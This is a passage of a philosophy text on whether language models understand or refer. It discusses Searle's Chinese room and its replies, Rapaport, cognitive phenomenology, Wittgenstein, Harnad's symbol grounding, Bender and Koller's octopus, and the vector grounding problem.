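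The second answer seems better for the question of how to recognise an intention. Whether a system needs intentions for its own words to mean anything is a separate question. The heating controller doesn't meet the standard this answer sets, because it has a record of what stopped the woman complaining but no representation of what she wants. It is harder to say whether language models meet it, since nearly all the evidence comes from their replies. Somebody would have to do for a speaker's purpose what Li and colleagues did for the beakers, by finding the model's representation of that purpose in the activations, changing it and checking that the reply changes to match.

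Grice's point about joint activity still applies to what the hearer does next. A clerk who didn't care about passengers could work out just as well that the man at the desk wanted the Windsor train, but wouldn't mention the gate.

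## Can symbol processing amount to understanding?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a man in a locked room who correctly answers questions in Chinese without knowing that anyone has asked him anything. He was arguing against *strong AI*, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them too. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of programs as tools for studying the mind.

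### The Chinese room

Searle had in mind the programs that Schank's group at Yale had built around scripts, but he thought his argument applied to any program, including Winograd's SHRDLU. In one of Searle's examples, a man in a restaurant gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Schank's programs could answer questions like "Did the man eat the hamburger?", although the story doesn't say. Schank used "understand" in a fairly modest sense, to mean that a program builds a chain linking the causes and events in a story. By 2015 he held that no computer could "understand when you tell it something".

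Searle knows no Chinese. In his thought experiment, he sits in a room with a set of rules in English, and people outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. He can recognise the characters only by their shapes.

| What Searle handles | What the people outside call it |
|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese writing | The script |
| Second batch | The story |
| Third batch | The questions |
| Rules in English for matching the batches | The program |
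| Characters he passes back | The answers |

Searle becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside the room can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't know there is a hamburger in the story. Since he does everything the computer does, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either. He says that he understands some German, though poorly, whereas the computer's understanding is "zero."

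The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises this as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version. Here *syntax* means handling symbols by their form alone, and *semantics* means what the symbols are about.

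1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither the same as minds nor enough to produce them.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. If his argument works, it applies to all three aspects of understanding, though *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) places the room at the border between syntax and semantics, which might suggest that only the cognitive aspect is at stake. The man in the room also misses the pragmatic aspect, because he doesn't know that the third batch contains questions or that he is answering them. Searle doesn't discuss packaging, but the argument extends to it easily. A rule could tell the man to reply differently when a certain character comes first, and he would follow it without knowing what the writer had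 emphasised.

### The man and the system

The most common reply, which Searle heard in Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The system also includes the rulebook, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper. The man does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand anything.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the calculations in his head. The man could then work outdoors, with the whole system inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word stands for a hamburger. A critic might say that some part of him understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that this part would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that one could also describe his stomach as processing information, and nobody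 wants to say that it understands.

This answer assumes that nothing inside the man can understand Chinese unless he does. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that we don't reason this way in other cases. A cricketer may catch a ball because parts of his brain solve equations that he couldn't solve himself.

David Cole strengthens the case against Searle by considering questions that people outside the room might ask in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" A program that could pass for a native speaker would need answers, and they wouldn't describe Searle's own height or breakfast. If the same rulebook also handled Korean, the Korean answers might express different opinions and deny any knowledge of Chinese. Cole concludes that if anyone understands Chinese here, it isn't the man with the rulebook, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no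 one understands it. Philosophers call this the *virtual mind* reply because it says that running the program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the machinery.

The experiments on language models make this reply more concrete. Suppose Searle worked through T5's calculations by hand for the story about the beakers. Some of the numbers on his scratch paper would represent the fact that the second beaker was empty. If somebody replaced the sheets with those numbers with sheets from another story, the instructions he passed out of the room would change to match. He would never know that there were any beakers, so questioning him would be a poor way to find out what the calculation represents.

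None of this proves that the system understands. Searle complained that his critics just insisted that it must, and in 1980 they had little evidence beyond the correct answers. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his consciousness. The size of the task is a reason not to trust this intuition much. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need more than 3,000 years to produce one token, and nobody has experience with a process on that scale.

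Daniel Dennett goes further and thinks that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it will soon be dead. Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding. The room's slowness shows only that imagining oneself inside it is a bad test of whether it understands.

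So the narrow argument fails as a proof. It shows that a man can run a program without understanding Chinese, which most of Searle's critics accept, but it doesn't show that running the program creates no understanding anywhere.

### Giving the computer a body

People at Yale suggested to Searle that the computer be put inside a robot, with a camera to see and arms and legs to act. A robot that had seen and fried hamburgers might know what the word "hamburger" stood for. Those who gave this reply conceded that the computer in the room understands nothing, but claimed that contact with the world would supply what is missing.

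Searle imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He just has more symbols to match. He also said that anyone who gives this reply has admitted that understanding takes more than handling symbols.

Ostapov responds to Searle with a robot of this kind, which he places at the fourth of his levels of understanding. A teacher can explain basic words to it by showing it things, and can then explain other words by definition. Ostapov argues that the robot and a person therefore learn in the same way which objects and actions go with which words, though they work on different physical principles. This is a sensible solution to the problem that a dictionary defines words only with other words. It doesn't answer Searle's argument, though, because the man in Searle's thought experiment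 could work through the object-recognition program too. Ostapov also says that we can't describe all the robot's actions formally, so we can't say that it follows only strict algorithms. He gives no example of such an action, and it is hard to think of one for a machine controlled by a computer.

Ostapov and Searle disagree even about cases as simple as arithmetic. Ostapov says a computer understands arithmetic because it does arithmetic. Searle says a computer that types "4" after "2 plus 2 equals" has no idea that "4" means anything.

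Jerry Fodor gave a better defence of the robot. He argued that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link between its symbols and the world, not that every link would be wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right sort was. The encyclopedia adds a case in which the robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside, working through his notebooks. Nobody would blame Searle for the damage, since he didn't do it. By the same reasoning, his failure to understand what the robot hears isn't evidence that the robot fails to understand it. The thought experiment doesn't settle the separate question of whether contact with the world can give symbols meaning.

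### Water pipes, sugar and sums

Others suggested a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker listening to a story. If the program doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

In his answer, Searle imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man follows the rulebook to turn the right taps, and the correct Chinese answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand it. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's firings but not its power to cause understanding, just as a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar.

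But a simulation can sometimes produce the real thing. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator, its sums are as good as the calculator's own. Whether a computer could understand a sentence by processing symbols therefore depends largely on whether understanding is more like a sum or more like sugar, which a simulation can't produce. Searle thought it was like sugar because he took it to be a biological product, as dependent on its chemistry as milk is. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might also understand things. He never said which causal powers understanding requires, or how an investigator could tell whether a Martian had them.

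Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that the pipe example relies on our ignorance. They imagined somebody who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is making such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Pipes may seem incapable of understanding for equally bad reasons.

In another argument, a patient's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so his behaviour never changes. Zenon Pylyshyn observed that on Searle's view the patient would presumably go on talking just as before, but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". It would be awkward to have to say when this happened. Searle could fairly reply that many real differences, such as the difference between being bald and not being bald, have no sharp boundary. But people can see someone going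 bald, whereas nobody else would notice any change in this patient.

The brain-simulator reply has become more important since 1980, because language models are neural networks. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that programs like Schank's didn't understand, but they thought that a machine organised more like a brain might. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, because the rulebook is too primitive to model how meanings are related, but it holds that language models do model these relations.

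This doesn't answer Searle's argument as he stated it. He allowed his opponents "any formal program you like", and a person with a pencil can do a neural network's multiplications too. The two authors also point out that the mathematics of quantum theory fits the way meanings shift with context, in people and in text from language models. That is weak evidence that the models understand, since they learned to predict text written by people. The authors' more important objection is that Searle confused handling meanings competently with being conscious of them.

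### What is missing from the room?

We use what other people say and do to judge whether they understand Chinese. According to the other-minds reply, we should judge a computer in the same way if it does equally well.

Searle replied that he was asking what it means to say that other people understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding must be more than producing the right output, because the Chinese room does that without understanding. The distinction is legitimate, but Searle then has to say what else understanding involves. If this extra thing makes no difference to anything a person does, natural selection could never have favoured the people who had it, and none of us could tell them from the people who didn't.

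In 1980 Searle called what a program lacks *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief may be about the rain. He later connected intentionality closely with consciousness, and by 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift to consciousness. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog and still not understand a sentence.

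Asking a computer whether it understands doesn't help settle the question. The encyclopedia describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words and, a few minutes later, agreed that Searle's argument applied to it. Neither answer is surprising, since its training text presumably included a lot of writing about Searle.

### Rapaport's way of turning semantics into syntax

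Most of these replies don't challenge Searle's third premise. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, denies it. He sets out his theory, *syntactic semantics*, in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007).

He starts from the usual definitions of syntax and semantics. Let *S* be a set of symbols and *M* the set of things they stand for. Syntax is the study of relations among the members of *S*. Semantics is the study of relations between members of *S* and members of *M*, such as the one between the word "water" and water.

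Suppose the system also takes in a representation of each thing, perhaps from a camera or a sensor in its hand. The system can combine the set of these representations, *M′*, with *S* to form a single set, *S ∪ M′*. The link between the word "water" and the feel of water is then a relation among members of one set, which by definition makes it syntax, something computers are good at.

Rapaport's example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. In 1887 her teacher spelled w-a-t-e-r into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other. Keller later said she learned at that moment that everything has a name. On Rapaport's account, she already had representations of the finger movements and of the water, and she gained a way to sort her ideas into words, things and the naming relation between them.

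He argues that the rest of us are in the same position, because our brains receive only patterns of nerve signals, never the water itself. Some of these signals stand for words and others for things. If relations among signals are enough for us to understand language, relations among symbols should be enough for a computer.

That leaves the question of how a system understands the representations in *M′*. Rapaport answers that we understand one set of symbols by means of another that we already understand, and that this chain has to end somewhere. He thinks it ends in a skill, whereas LEIBNIZ's definitions ended in words whose meanings Ostapov took to be obvious. A pupil may understand algebra only in the sense of knowing how to move the terms about, and Rapaport thinks all understanding is ultimately like this.

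Rapaport doesn't claim that Searle could learn everything about hamburgers by reading. The man in the room would need representations of how they look, feel and smell, so Rapaport is assuming something like the robot. He is also puzzled by Searle's idea of machine vision. Searle once wrote that a standard vision program would take in a scene and eventually print "There is a car coming toward me," but Rapaport would expect a decent program to respond by moving out of the way.

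Jason Ford objected that Keller's experience of the water already meant something to her before anyone spelled the word, whereas a sensor's output means nothing to a computer. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, replied that signals have no meaning in advance and acquire it from their connections with other signals, in brains as in computers. He also thinks it is circular to say that brains produce understanding because they have the power to do so. He is right, but Ford's objection doesn't depend on Searle's appeal to biology. A filing cabinet can keep the label "water" next to a record of a temperature, and we don't think that it understands the label. A connection between two items must have some effect before it amounts to understanding, and Rapaport's definition of syntax doesn't specify which effect.

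The most serious objection to Rapaport's theory is that it leaves out the world. A dictionary defines every word using other words, so someone who knew only the dictionary would never learn what the words refer to. Rapaport replies that a brain is just as closed off from the world, since all its information consists of nerve firings. In *What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2003), he accepts the consequence that external objects play very little part in communication. On his account, when he warns a friend about a large bee, he is describing his own representation of a bee, though if there is also a real bee, the friend should beware of it.

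The joke shows what is wrong with the theory. The friend wants to know about the bee, and whether the warning is true depends on the bee. We may learn about things only through our representations of them, but that doesn't mean we are talking about the representations. An astronomer who sees Saturn only through a telescope is still talking about Saturn. Rapaport's theory may well describe the processing a system needs to handle meanings, but he leaves the connection between that processing and real bees and real water mostly to chance and causation.

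These arguments mainly concern the cognitive aspect. Rapaport turns to the pragmatic aspect when he explains that people with different internal connections communicate by negotiating. If Cassie uses a word in a way that Oscar doesn't follow, he can't reprogram her, so he has to ask what she meant.

Rapaport is cautious about language models, even though they do so much with relations among symbols. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025), he says that they operate syntactically and that it is not at all clear that they understand language. But he rejects the quick argument that a language model only stitches words together according to probabilities. He replies that, at the same level of description, a person only fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that those firings produce meaning. Nissani (2025) is more pessimistic. *Large Language Models Understanding*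 uses a new thought experiment to argue that an "ambiguity barrier" keeps language models from attaching their words to definite concepts.

### Two men listen to the news

Galen Strawson gave the best-known argument that understanding has an experience of its own. In *Mental Reality* (1994), he imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences. Strawson says that Jacques has an experience of understanding besides the sounds and any pictures or feelings they call up. In *Cognitive phenomenology*, Strawson (2011) generalises the point and holds that conscious experience is cognitive as well as sensory.

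Jack can probably tell from the tone of the broadcast that somebody is reporting something, and the stress will suggest that certain words matter more than others. He gets a little of the pragmatic and communicative aspects but none of the cognitive one. So if Strawson is right, the experience Jack lacks is mostly that of grasping what the sentences state.

A sceptic can say that the contrast between the two men may be sensory, since Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous stream. Nes, in *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, defends the view that a fluent hearer's grasp of meaning is itself part of the experience. Ambiguous sentences give this view some support. "The box was in the pen" sounds the same whether one thinks of a playpen or a writing pen, yet one can notice the switch from one reading to the other. A sceptic can still suspect that only a mental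 picture changes.

David Pitt argued in 2004 that each conscious thought has a distinctive experience of its own, as red and green do. Someone who is consciously thinking that Petya is leaving knows at once that he is thinking this, and not that Ivan is leaving. Pitt held that he could know this directly only if the two thoughts were experienced differently. The argument is ingenious, but a person might have some reliable way of keeping track of his thoughts that doesn't depend on how they feel. A computer can report which file is open, and nobody supposes that it does so by having a different experience of each file.

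*The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) distinguishes believing a fact from grasping it. Someone who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. According to an *inferential* theory, they don't grasp it because the belief has too few connections with their other thoughts. Bourget prefers the *phenomenal* theory, according to which they lack the conscious experience. He gives a more familiar example in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*. Everyone knows that life is short, but few of us fully grasp it, and those who do may reconsider how they spend their time.

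Both examples are convincing, but they don't show that understanding a sentence requires the experience. The person who sees no colours can follow "Ripe tomatoes are red", answer questions about it and pass it on to a shopper. Being unable to see colours matters only for some purposes, such as picking a ripe tomato by eye. And if grasping that life is short changes how people live, it has a function, which a defender of the inferential theory can try to describe without mentioning experience.

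Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, applies the same concern to language models and suggests that even a body might not be enough for machine intelligence. If true, this would weaken the robot reply. Engineers also couldn't act on it, since nobody knows how to give a robot conscious experience or check whether it has any.

### Knowing how to go on

*Functionalists* hold that something is a mental state because of the job it does, just as anything that keeps a door open is a doorstop. On their view, a person understands a sentence if it leaves them in a state that lets them draw the right conclusions, answer questions and act sensibly on it. The person may also have a special experience, but functionalists consider it a sign of understanding rather than part of it.

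Ludwig Wittgenstein wasn't a functionalist, but his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best arguments for separating understanding from experience. In one passage, a man writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and an observer says he can continue the series himself. The observer may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply continued the series with no particular thought. None of these is the understanding itself. He might think of the formula without being able to use it, and if he felt a flash of insight and then wrote 30, we would say he had been wrong to think he understood.

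Timing gives another reason to doubt that understanding is an experience. Wittgenstein asks when a person can play chess, and whether it is all the time or only while he is making a move. Jacques understands French even while he is asleep, but he has no experience of understanding that lasts all night. Understanding French seems to be an ability, which he has whether or not he is using it. Understanding a particular news report is a little less clear, because he does it at a particular time, but we would still find out whether he had understood it by asking him what had happened.

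The feeling of understanding can also mislead. Anderson's physical education students tended to take the prisoner for a wrestler. That reading made good sense, and they had no reason to feel that they had missed anything. The encyclopedia describes a stranger case, in which a man is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and says "12", but his conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. It would be odd to insist that he hadn't understood the question when he had just answered it.

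Dennett also thinks Searle confused the claim that syntax can't give rise to semantics with the claim that it can't give rise to consciousness of semantics. On this view, the Chinese room argument supports at most the second claim.

A defender of experience can answer that understanding takes both the ability and the experience, and that someone who has only one of them has something less than understanding. No one can refute this, since it is partly a claim about how to use the word. But it fits badly with what we want to know when we ask whether somebody understood. A newsreader who wonders whether Jacques followed the report wants to know whether he has learned what happened.

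Treating understanding as an ability also accounts better for the three aspects, because each involves different abilities. A hearer can work out who owns the skis now, notice that the stress in "Anna only gave the BOOK to Ben" means she didn't give him the pen, or pass the salt when somebody asks whether he can. He may be good at one of these and bad at another. An experience of understanding would not be very good evidence for any of these abilities, and it would be much the same sort of evidence for all of them.

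Wittgenstein's work, however, gives only uncertain support to the claim that machines understand. He wrote that we say only of human beings, and of things like them, that they think. He also saw speaking as part of a way of life in which people give orders, tell jokes and thank one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports two recent applications of his ideas. O'Connor concludes that behaviour alone can't settle whether a language model is a fellow participant in such activities. Mollema accepts that language models are language users in a functional sense, but regards going on to apply psychological words like "understands" to them as a "functionalist temptation". It is hard to say in what respects a thing must be like a human being for us to say that it thinks. Wittgenstein, who died in 1951, gave no list, and he didn't need one, because in his lifetime only human beings could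 hold a conversation.

On the functionalist view, a system without conscious experience could understand a sentence if it had the relevant abilities. But it may be impossible to have all those abilities without being conscious. David Chalmers uses the patient with the chips to argue that an exact copy of a brain's organisation would have the same experiences as the brain. Language models aren't copies of brains, so his argument doesn't show whether they have experiences.

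What would a system lack if it had the abilities but no experience? Wittgenstein considered a similar case in a person. Most people find that a word becomes a mere sound if they say it ten times over. He asked what someone who never noticed this would be missing, and compared the lack to having no ear for music. Such a person might get less out of poetry but could still work perfectly well at the information desk.

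## Do a machine's words refer to the world?

A traveller who asks the clerk about the Windsor train wants to end up in Windsor. Rapaport's theory explains meaning through connections inside the system, but the town is outside it, which is the same problem the theory had with the bee. *Grounding* is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they stand for. A language model trained only on text has never seen Windsor. Two well-known towns also share the name, one in England with a royal castle and one in Ontario, across the river from Detroit. When the model writes "Windsor", does the word refer to either of them?

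### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to other strings she doesn't understand, which Harnad called a merry-go-round. He thought the task difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Scholars who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way, and he compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to do so.

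Harnad asked what could give a system's symbols a meaning of their own, whether or not the system understands them. This is a narrower question than the one Searle raised with his Chinese room. The words in a book mean something only because readers interpret them, and Harnad thought the same was true of the symbols in a program.

Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a remedy. He argued that a system needs two kinds of representation that are not symbols. An *iconic* representation copies the shape that a thing projects onto the senses, which lets the system judge how alike two horses look. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules and other things that look like them. The symbol "horse" then names whatever this representation picks out. Once some symbols are connected to the senses, the system can learn others from definitions. Someone who can recognise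 horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is "a horse with stripes", will recognise a zebra when she sees one.

So not every word needs a detector. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a learner who already knows enough of the defining words can learn the rest from definitions, and uses graph theory to study how large that starting vocabulary must be. Ostapov wanted his primitives to serve as this vocabulary, but he assumed their meanings were obvious. On Harnad's account, a learner could learn "Windsor" from "the town on the Thames with a royal castle", provided that "town" and "castle" eventually lead back to things she can recognise. A model trained only on text has no words that lead back to things it can recognise.

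### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation *M ⊆ E × I*, where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. A pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to *M* if somebody can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. This is close to Kibrik's view that a hearer must recover what the speaker had in mind.

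They argue that intents concern things outside language, such as a door somebody wants open, while text contains only *form*, the marks themselves. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because a learner who sees only forms has no way to work out which intent goes with each one.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting what each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. Later she reports that a bear is chasing her and that she has two sticks. Bender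 and Koller thought the octopus would be found out because it doesn't know what the words "coconut" and "stick" stand for.

Critics have attacked almost every part of this argument, and the evidence was the easiest part to attack. Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2 gave useless advice about the bear and got simple sums wrong, and they suggested that any pure language model would fail at arithmetic too. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, describes how the blogger Gwern Branwen gave similar prompts to GPT-3, which got the sums right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about bears. The essay adds that the original trials were unfair because GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, which are not lists of truths. For example, people are more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk", because everyone already knows that pigs walk.

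The same essay defends the octopus argument against this kind of reply. Bender and Koller offered the bear as an illustration of what the octopus lacks, and claimed only that *some* sufficiently sensitive test would expose it. That rescues the argument from GPT-3 but makes it hard to refute, since a model that passes one test may always fail another that nobody has thought of. There is also no obvious reason why an octopus clever enough to predict small talk could not learn to predict conversations about catapults, since the islander receives only text in both cases.

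The deeper objections are to the premises. One is that form and meaning are not as separate as the argument requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that people tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and to put words for related things close together. Text therefore carries traces of the world it describes. These traces help the octopus learn that coconuts grow on trees, though it might still not recognise a coconut. Another objection is that the definition of meaning requires the wrong thing.

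### Names with a history

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's mind. Philosophers call this view *externalism*. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies it to language models.

Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke refers to Peano even though everything he knows about him comes from one mistaken sentence he has just read, and his one substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead.

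*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, summarises Kripke's explanation of how names refer. Parents name a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Each person who learns the name must intend to use it to refer to the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone far along this chain can then refer to the person named without being able to describe him correctly.

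Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. He imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids because a different liquid had figured in the history of each word. Reference can also depend on experts. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but one who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" is wrong, because he uses "beech" for whatever tree experts call a beech.

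The text a language model learns from has this kind of history. Some of what it learned about Windsor came from people who lived there or caught trains there, and the rest from people who learned the name from others. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's word to refer to the town, even if the model places it in Scotland. It doesn't matter that the model has received only strings of characters, because Luke also had only a string and couldn't have traced its history.

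On this view, it matters whether the model belongs to the community whose chain leads back to the town. The main obstacle is Kripke's condition about intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version, on which speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to use the word as others do, which small children have and ants lack. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this intention, but warn against asking more of a model than of a child.

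One thought experiment imagines Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. In time he learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that when he writes "Peano", he refers to the mathematician Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation doesn't rule out reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we readily assume he has the intentions needed to refer.

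Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a model's words could refer even if the model belongs to no speech community, because its output depends on its training text having been intelligible. Photocopies also show that membership may not be needed. "Windsor" on a photocopied timetable refers to Windsor, as it does on the original, but nobody thinks the photocopier has referred to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same distinction when they ask whether a model's *words* refer and set aside whether the *model* does.

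The name "Windsor" is harder for this account when it could refer to either of two places, since the training text contains both chains. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model exposed to many communities may use words whose reference is partly indeterminate, and they think this happens to people on a smaller scale. If the user has just mentioned Detroit, the Ontario chain is presumably the right one. But then something inside the model has to respond to the mention of Detroit, so the name's history alone no longer determines which place it refers to.

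### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look inside the model from the start. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", though there is no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", though there can't be one. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent. We would call all of these stamps because people (or ants) pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered.

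According to *conceptual-role* theories, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill give an example from physics, *f = m · a*. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and people can think with it without knowing what mass ultimately is. Whether a model has meanings of this kind depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and the fact that it learned from text doesn't settle that.

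Piantadosi and Hill think text could teach the right relations, because human concepts produced the text, and one can often work back from an effect to its cause, as physicists worked back from the moon's movements to gravity. They cite a mathematical result that measurements of a single quantity over time can sometimes reveal the shape of a system with many dimensions. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It was never given zinc ions as input, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

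This theory can distinguish the two Windsors, because one is connected with castles and the other with Detroit. It has more trouble distinguishing real places from fictional ones. A model that has read George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* and its critics may have a richer concept of the fictional town than of many real villages, so the richness of a concept's connections doesn't determine whether the place is real. The model will have connected "Middlemarch" with "fictional", but "fictional" is another word with a conceptual role. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, so something else has to explain why a particular one fits our world.

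Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others. But it seems necessary for the name of a town, at least when someone uses that name to buy a ticket there.

Their theory also makes meanings vary from person to person, since no two people connect "Windsor" with exactly the same things. Dr Lauben's name raised the same problem on a smaller scale, and the same solution applies here. Two speakers need to share only as many of these connections as their purpose requires.

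### What would make a vector about Windsor?

Neural networks work on *vectors*, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't by itself connect the networks' words to the world, and they call this new version of the difficulty the *vector grounding problem*. They found that part of the confusion about it comes from researchers using "grounding" for five different relations.

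| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with "Windsor" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The town itself |
| Sensorimotor | A word and a sensory or motor representation | A remembered view of the castle |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Town", "castle" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | The clerk and the traveller settle which Windsor they mean |
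| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | An entry in a railway database |

Only the first kind connects a representation to the town itself. The others connect one representation to another, so we still have to explain what makes the second one about anything. The same objection applies to Harnad's remedy, since the output of a horse detector is also inside the system.

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain referential grounding using two conditions from philosophers' theories of mental representation. First, an internal state must carry information about a thing because of some causal link with it, and the system must use this information. This isn't enough, because a representation can be mistaken, while smoke carries information about fire but can never be mistaken about it. So the second condition is that learning or natural selection has given the state a function. For example,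 certain brain cells evolved to detect edges in what we see, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is mistaken.

Models meet the first condition indirectly. The text they learn from was written by people who had dealings with towns, and it reflects where the towns are. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from several language models' representations of them. The probes did better than chance, and better still on larger models. A match between a model's internal map and a real one proves little by itself, because with enough ingenuity one can match almost any two sets of things, but this match has a causal explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to people who can refer to enriched uranium even though hardly any of them have been near it.

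The second condition is harder to meet. A network trained to predict the next token is judged by whether it matches its training text. If that text says that Windsor is in Scotland, predicting "Scotland" counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training on human feedback changes this. Raters compare answers partly for truthfulness, so the network's reward depends partly on where Windsor is. They think this gives the network the function of getting such facts right, so if it later writes "Scotland", it misrepresents where the town is. They believe that even a base model, which hasn't had this later training, can temporarily take on a function of this sort. For example, when a prompt lists a few colour words with their numerical codes, the model may have to supply the correct code for another colour.

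This is the weakest step in the argument. Raters reward answers that match what they already believe or can look up, without going to Windsor to check. One could equally say that the network's function is to please the raters, which it does just as well by repeating a mistake they share. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can fail often and still keep its function, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. That is true, but the objection is about which function the network has, not how well it performs it. Which function it has may depend on how carefully the raters check. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

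### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also start from the fact that a model is connected to the world through people. They conclude that models avoid the grounding problem, without solving it, by working on content that people have already grounded.

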